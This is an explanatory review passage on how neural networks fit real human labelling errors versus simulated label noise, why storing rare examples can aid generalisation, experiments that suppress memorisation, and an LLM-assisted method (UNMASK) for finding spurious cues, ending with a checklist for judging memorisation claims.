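An experimenter who plants a fault knows where it is, and she usually picks one that is easy to measure. Real data are harder to study because people's labelling errors follow patterns, some correctly labelled examples are so unusual that a network can learn them only by storing them, and the experimenter has no list of the shortcuts.

### Human labelling errors follow patterns

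Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) collected real errors for *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* by paying online workers to relabel the CIFAR-10 training images. Three workers labelled each image, and all three agreed on only 60% of the images. A single worker's label was wrong about 18% of the time. The workers confused trucks with automobiles far more often than other pairs of classes. A transition matrix can reproduce that pattern, but not how mistakes depend on the individual image.

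A label from the web can also be wrong because the image belongs to none of the dataset's classes. In *Beyond Synthetic Noise*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2019) searched for images by class name and paid people to check the results. The wrong images resembled the intended class more than randomly mislabelled ones do. A search for "cow" might return a milk carton, for example. Such a picture has no true label among the dataset's classes, so the experimenter cannot calculate the retained fraction for it.

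These patterns change how training proceeds. Tänzer and colleagues found that BERT ignores wrong labels for several epochs before it memorises them, but they generated those labels at random. In *NOISEBENCH*, Merdjanovska, Aynetdinov and Akbik (2024) studied real errors in the same kind of task, which was to find names in news text. They collected six faulty sets of labels for the same sentences, then made simulated versions with similar amounts of error. In the versions with class-dependent noise, each class replaced each other class about as often as in the real labels. The versions with uniform noise did not preserve these rates.

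The table gives F1 for finding names in clean test data. Training on clean labels gave an F1 of 94.0. Label error is 100 minus the F1 of the training labels themselves.

| Source of the labels | Label error | F1, real errors | F1, class-dependent noise | F1, uniform noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 5.5% | 89.8 | 93.7 | 93.8 |
| Online workers, best answer | 15.3% | 86.7 | 88.9 | 92.8 |
| Online workers, majority vote | 36.6% | 70.5 | 72.4 | 88.4 |
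| Matching names to a database | 31.3% | 70.8 | 74.5 | 90.0 |
| Hand-written rules and older models | 40.4% | 65.9 | 63.1 | 91.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 45.6% | 62.6 | 68.6 | 89.7 |

On average, real errors did 17 points more damage than uniform noise but only 2.5 points more than class-dependent noise. In one case, the class-dependent noise did more damage. The 2.5-point gap may be an underestimate, because the class-dependent versions contained slightly to considerably more error than the real ones.

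Merdjanovska and colleagues then trained for 100 epochs and compared the model's answers on the training sentences with both the faulty and the correct labels. With class-dependent noise, the answers at first matched the correct labels more closely, and the model fitted the errors only later. With real errors, the answers matched the faulty labels more closely from the start. The same happened with German text and with a smaller model. It also happened in a model with random starting weights, although they tried that with only one set of labels.

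### Why networks fit real errors at once

News reports often refer to a sports team by the name of its city. Suppose a dataset contains 100 such mentions, and annotators wrongly label 70 of them as locations. A model that labels every city name as a location matches 70 of the given labels and none of the correct ones, without memorising any mention. If 70 errors were instead scattered at random over 1,000 mentions of organisations, the best general rule would be to label them all as organisations, which would match all 1,000 correct labels but only 930 of the given ones.

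Random errors pull the network in many directions and partly cancel out, whereas errors with something in common pull it the same way from the first step. The test results fit this explanation. For most of the faulty sets, the trained model often labelled organisations as locations if their names had been mislabelled in training. The model trained on clean labels did not.

Merdjanovska and colleagues call the result immediate memorisation. Their curves cannot show whether the model stored individual errors or learned a wrong rule, because both raise agreement with the faulty labels. The memorisation score can help distinguish the two, since a model that learned a wrong rule still gives the wrong label to an example left out of its training.

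Lim, Larson and Leach (2024), in *Robust Testing for Deep Learning using Human Label Noise*, estimated this score for human errors in CIFAR-10 by training 1,500 networks on different subsets, and did the same for class-dependent noise with the same transition matrix. More of the human errors than the class-dependent ones were predictable without training on them, meaning that networks gave the wrong label more than 60% of the time whether or not the image was in the training set. Many of these images formed tight groups, such as similar-looking deer that people had labelled "horse".

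Yet a larger share of the *simulated* errors had low memorisation scores. The networks often failed to fit those labels even when trained on them, which also makes the difference between the two probabilities small. Experimenters should therefore report both probabilities as well as the score. Lim, Larson and Leach also suggest a more realistic planted fault, relabelling whole groups of similar images. On CIFAR-10 with 35% of labels wrong, training methods designed for noisy labels lost 4.5 to 9.0 points more accuracy with this fault than with errors placed near a network's class boundaries.

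### Early stopping with real errors

Early stopping depends on the network learning the rule before it learns the errors. To find the most early stopping could achieve, Merdjanovska and colleagues used the clean test set to pick the best epoch, which nobody could do in practice. The average F1 over the clean data and the six faulty sets rose only from 77.2 to 77.8. The comparison run lasted 10 epochs, so the gain over a much longer run might be larger.

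Removing every sentence with a wrong label, which again requires knowing the correct labels, gave 86.0. Further training on only 100 correctly labelled sentences gave 82.7. The best of the six practical methods reached 78.4. Checking a small part of the data by hand therefore looks more useful than searching for the right moment to stop training.

No one appears to have independently reproduced the NoiseBench training curves, and later results on images are mixed. Lim, Larson and Leach's experiment supports the idea that networks learn some human errors as patterns. However, Bathula and Joshi found that the effective rank of the gradients rose and fell during training on human errors in CIFAR-10 much as it did with random ones. Their label set may help explain this, because it used a wrong label whenever any of the three workers had given one, and so probably included many slips that the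 other two did not make.

Measurements of memorisation also become harder to interpret when label errors depend on the image. Baygorrea and Gomes tested only simulated noise, and they warn that their measure may count learnable patterns as memorisation in such cases. Early stopping is not always worthwhile, even with random labels. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová propose as a general hypothesis that large, deep image networks with competitive accuracy do not benefit from it, and their results held with data augmentation and other common training settings.

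### Why rare examples may need storing

Storing a shuffled label rarely helps with new data because the label is wrong, but storing an unusual example with a correct label can help. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, starts from the observation that a class contains many kinds of example. Photographs of birds, for example, vary by species, angle and background. A few kinds are common, but the rare ones, called the "long tail", together make up a substantial part of the data.

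Suppose 1,000 photographs of cows and camels include some rare breeds, which a network cannot classify until it has seen an example, and some oddities a hundred times rarer. If the network stores a photograph of one of these animals, it can recognise others of the same kind. Otherwise it guesses and is right half the time.

| Kind | Number of kinds | Frequency of each | Kinds seen exactly once | Accuracy gained by storing those photographs |
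|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare breeds | 200 | 1 in 1,000 | about 74 | 3.7 points |
| Oddities | 2,000 | 1 in 100,000 | about 20 | 0.01 points |

Storing the 20 oddities is almost useless, but nobody can tell from a single photograph whether it shows a rare breed or an oddity, so the network has to store all 94 to get the 3.7 points.

Wrong labels do not necessarily change this. If 10% of the 94 photographs are mislabelled, storing them all still gains about 3 points, because the correct labels help more often than the wrong ones mislead. But when a network has been trained on many similar animals, it can infer the right label from them, and storing a wrong one may do harm. Most shuffled labels in an ordinary dataset belong to such typical examples, so shuffling mainly tests memorisation where it is least useful.

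Feldman proved a general version, in which the learner's expected error is at least

lowest possible error + τ × (expected number of one-off examples it gets wrong)

Here τ is the average frequency of the kinds that appear exactly once, about 0.0008 in the example. A network that guesses gets 47 of the 94 wrong, which again gives about 3.7 points (47 × 0.0008).

He also calculated a larger case with 50,000 examples drawn from 50,000 kinds, where the i-th most common kind has a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the examples are then the only one of their kind, and τ is 0.47/50,000. With ten classes, guessing is wrong nine times in ten, so not storing these examples raises the error rate by about 0.17 × 0.9 × 0.47, or 7 percentage points.

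The proof assumes that the network cannot predict a rare kind from the others. If shape alone identifies every breed of cow, the network gains nothing from storing the breeds. Experiments are needed to show how often this assumption holds in real data.

### Removing the memorised examples

Feldman and Zhang tested the theory by removing examples with high memorisation scores and retraining. On ImageNet, this lowered test accuracy by about 0.8 points more than removing the same number of images at random. The difference is modest, but if memorised examples were mostly useless, removing them should have done less harm than removing random ones.

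The theory also predicts that a stored example should help with the few new images that resemble it. To check this, they measured the influence of training image i on test image j:

influence(i, j) = P[correct on j, training with i] − P[correct on j, training without i]

They looked for pairs from the same class with an influence of at least 0.15, where the training image had a memorisation score of at least 0.25.

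| Dataset | Pairs found | Test images affected | Affected by only one training image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 35 | 33 (0.33%) | 31 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,015 | 888 (8.88%) | 774 |
| ImageNet | 1,641 | 1,462 (2.92%) | 1,298 |

Next they removed the training images in the CIFAR-100 pairs, which made up at most about 2% of the training set. Average test accuracy over 100 runs fell from 76.06% to 73.52%. Accuracy on the 888 test images in the pairs fell from 72.1% to 45.4%, which accounts for nearly all of the overall loss. The benefit of memorising the training images was therefore almost entirely limited to those test images, as the theory predicts.

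There are two reasons to read the CIFAR-100 figure cautiously. First, the dataset contains many near-duplicates, and pairs with an influence above 0.4 were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series. More than 80% of the pairs were below that level, and most of those showed similar but separate scenes. Second, Feldman and Zhang measured the drop in accuracy on the same test images they had used to choose which training images to remove. Removing those training images would probably reduce accuracy less on a fresh test set.

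MNIST has little variety and many examples of each digit, so memorisation matters much less there. Many experiments with planted faults use MNIST, so they may underestimate how much a network loses when training prevents it from memorising examples. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorising rare examples can also help a model with new combinations of features.

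### Suppressing memorisation during ordinary training

Removing an example also removes anything general the network could have learned from it. Becker and colleagues instead kept the data and discouraged memorisation by penalising the network whenever the random-label layer described earlier succeeded. Without the penalty, that layer eventually predicted about 70% of the random labels on ImageNet.

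A low score early in training might only mean that the extra layer had not had time to learn. To check, they froze copies of the network saved after each epoch and trained a new extra layer on each. The new layers still scored poorly on the early copies, so the rise in score reflects a change in the network's features. They also attached extra layers at different depths. The one after the first block predicted almost none of the random labels, while those after later blocks did much better.

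If p is the probability that the extra layer gives to an image's random label, the penalty for the main network is

−λ log(1 − p)

where λ sets its strength. (The paper prints the formula without the minus sign, which would reward memorisation.) With λ = 1, the penalty is 0.01 when p is 0.01, but 4.6 when p is 0.99. The extra layer keeps trying to identify each image, and the main network learns features that make this difficult.

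The 1.5-point gain in test accuracy on ImageNet came with lower training accuracy. With ten extra layers, each using different random labels, test accuracy reached 69.2% instead of 68.5%. A control experiment used new random labels every epoch, so there was nothing to memorise. The penalty then gave no improvement, which suggests that the gain depended on the fixed labels.

Test accuracy on CIFAR-100 dropped even at small values of λ, while training accuracy did not change. An earlier version of the work, *Learned Random Label Predictions as a Neural Network Complexity Metric* (Becker and Risse, 2024), used only CIFAR-100. It found no improvement from reducing memorisation and questioned whether memorisation and generalisation are directly related. That conclusion looks too general now that the ImageNet results are available.

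Becker and colleagues explain the difference by undersampling. If a class has many examples, a network that cannot store them has to learn what they really have in common. If it has few, what they share may be an accident of the selection, so remembering individual images works better. Several of their experiments bear on this:

- A vision transformer, the kind of network they used on ImageNet, also did worse with the penalty on CIFAR-100. The type of network therefore does not explain the difference.
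- On parts of ImageNet, the penalty helped only when the part was a large fraction of the whole.
- In a version of ImageNet with very unequal classes, the penalised network failed to learn classes with fewer than about 80 training images. On larger classes, the effect went both ways.
- When they added wrong labels to ImageNet, the penalty improved test accuracy substantially, as expected if the network can fit those labels only by storing them.

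The experiment with parts of ImageNet is the most direct, because it changes only the amount of data and not the task. The result for unequal classes supports the same conclusion, but that experiment used a penalty ten times as strong as the best one for ordinary ImageNet, which may have exaggerated the harm.

Undersampling only partly explains the CIFAR-100 result. Some of the test images are near-copies of training images, which gives a network that memorises an unfair advantage. The penalty did less harm when these copies were replaced with new images. The penalty also failed to help a language model classify questions from Yahoo! Answers, but that experiment did not vary the amount of text, so it does not test the undersampling explanation.

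It is also unclear how much memorisation the penalty removes from the network as a whole. A new layer trained on the penalised network's final features predicted only about 15% of the random labels, so those features contained less information about individual images. But layers 2 to 6 contained more than before. When Becker and colleagues applied the penalty after all 12 layers, this shift disappeared, and so did the gain in test accuracy. The gain may therefore come from a change in where the network memorises rather than a reduction in how much it memorises.

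### Finding a shortcut that nobody planted

In the Bias-in-Bios experiments, the researchers already suspected gender. With a new dataset, somebody first has to think of the cue. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, give this task to a language model and then test whether the trained classifier uses what it suggests. Their main example is MultiNLI, where a classifier decides whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The method has four steps:

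1. A language model reads training examples without their labels and suggests surface patterns. It writes each as a short program that returns true or false, such as "the second sentence contains *no*, *not* or *never*".
2. After repairing faulty programs and merging similar ones, the researchers run the rest on the training data. They keep patterns that go with a label in one part of the data and again in another part.
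3. They look at examples where the pattern is present but the label is not the one it usually goes with. If the classifier predicts the usual label more often there than when the pattern is absent, the pattern goes on to the last step.
4. A language model edits examples to remove the pattern without changing the correct label. The program confirms that the pattern is gone, and a second language model checks the meaning.

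The classifier counts as using the cue if the edits reduce its average probability for the usual label by a statistically significant amount. For example, replacing "not" with other wording in one pair of sentences might reduce the probability of "contradiction" from 80% to 65%, even though the correct answer is the same.

For MultiNLI, the language model suggested 625 patterns, and ten remained after step 2. BERT used nine of them and RoBERTa six. The table shows five, with the drop in probability for BERT. The odds ratio measures how strongly a pattern is associated with its label. If contradictions make up half the examples with a pattern (odds of 1) and a quarter of those without it (odds of 1/3), the ratio is 3.

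| Pattern | Usual label | Odds ratio | Drop | BERT uses it | RoBERTa uses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sentences share more than two words | Follows | 3.5 | 15.0 | Yes | Yes |
| The second sentence is over 1.5 times as long | Neither | 3.3 | 11.1 | Yes | Yes |
| The second sentence contains a negation | Contradicts | 2.9 | 7.9 | Yes | Yes |
| Opposite absolutes, such as "all" and "nothing" | Contradicts | 8.1 | 10.1 | Yes | No |
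| "Always", "all" or "every", then "never", "none" or "no" | Contradicts | 10.0 | 7.4 | No | No |

So a strong correlation in the data is a poor guide to what a classifier uses. RoBERTa barely reacted to some patterns that affected BERT, although both had trained on the same examples. The last row is weaker evidence than Ravuru and Srivastava suggest. BERT's drop of 7.4 points is larger than its drops for two of the patterns that passed, but the pattern in this row occurs in only 1% of contradictions, so the test may have had too few examples to confirm that BERT uses it.

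On film reviews, the method found sentiment words that correlated strongly with the labels, but none of the 13 it could test passed the last step. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this, because such words are part of what the task measures. The edits also had to preserve the sentiment, so a replacement for "awful" would presumably be negative too. The result therefore doesn't mean the classifier ignores sentiment words.

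They then used the patterns to make the classifiers rely on them less. On HANS, a test in which shared words are often misleading, BERT's accuracy rose from 52.4% to 65.0% and RoBERTa's from 74.5% to 78.6%. On CivilComments, the patterns covered six of the eight demographic groups that people had labelled, but missed men and women. Retraining BERT's last layer on data balanced by these patterns raised worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8%, about the same as the 70.1% that earlier researchers reached with human group labels. With a different training method, however, a simple list of words that go with each label worked better than the UNMASK patterns.

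In a check of 100 accepted edits, 94 preserved the correct label. An edit can still change other things, and edits often removed several patterns at once, so the drop in probability may overstate the effect of any single pattern. The method cannot find cues that are hard to write as a short program, such as topic or style, so the data may contain shortcuts even if it finds none.

### A checklist for claims about memorisation

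These questions help in judging a paper that claims its model generalises or memorises:

- Does "memorise" mean using a shortcut, storing individual examples, or both?
- How many labels were actually wrong, and could a random draw return the true one?
- Did the wrong labels come from chance or from people? If from people, could the model have learned them as a pattern?
- How many wrong labels would a model match without storing any?
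- Did the researchers test on data where the suspected cue does not help, and report the worst group as well as the average?
- Did they remove near-copies of training examples from the test set? For a language model, did they write the test questions after its training data ended?
- Is there a control that could expose a false result, such as an untrained network, labels redrawn every epoch or random rewards?
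- Does the result hold for several runs, more than one dataset and different numbers of examples per class?
- If a remedy reduces memorisation, what happens to accuracy on rare but correctly labelled examples?
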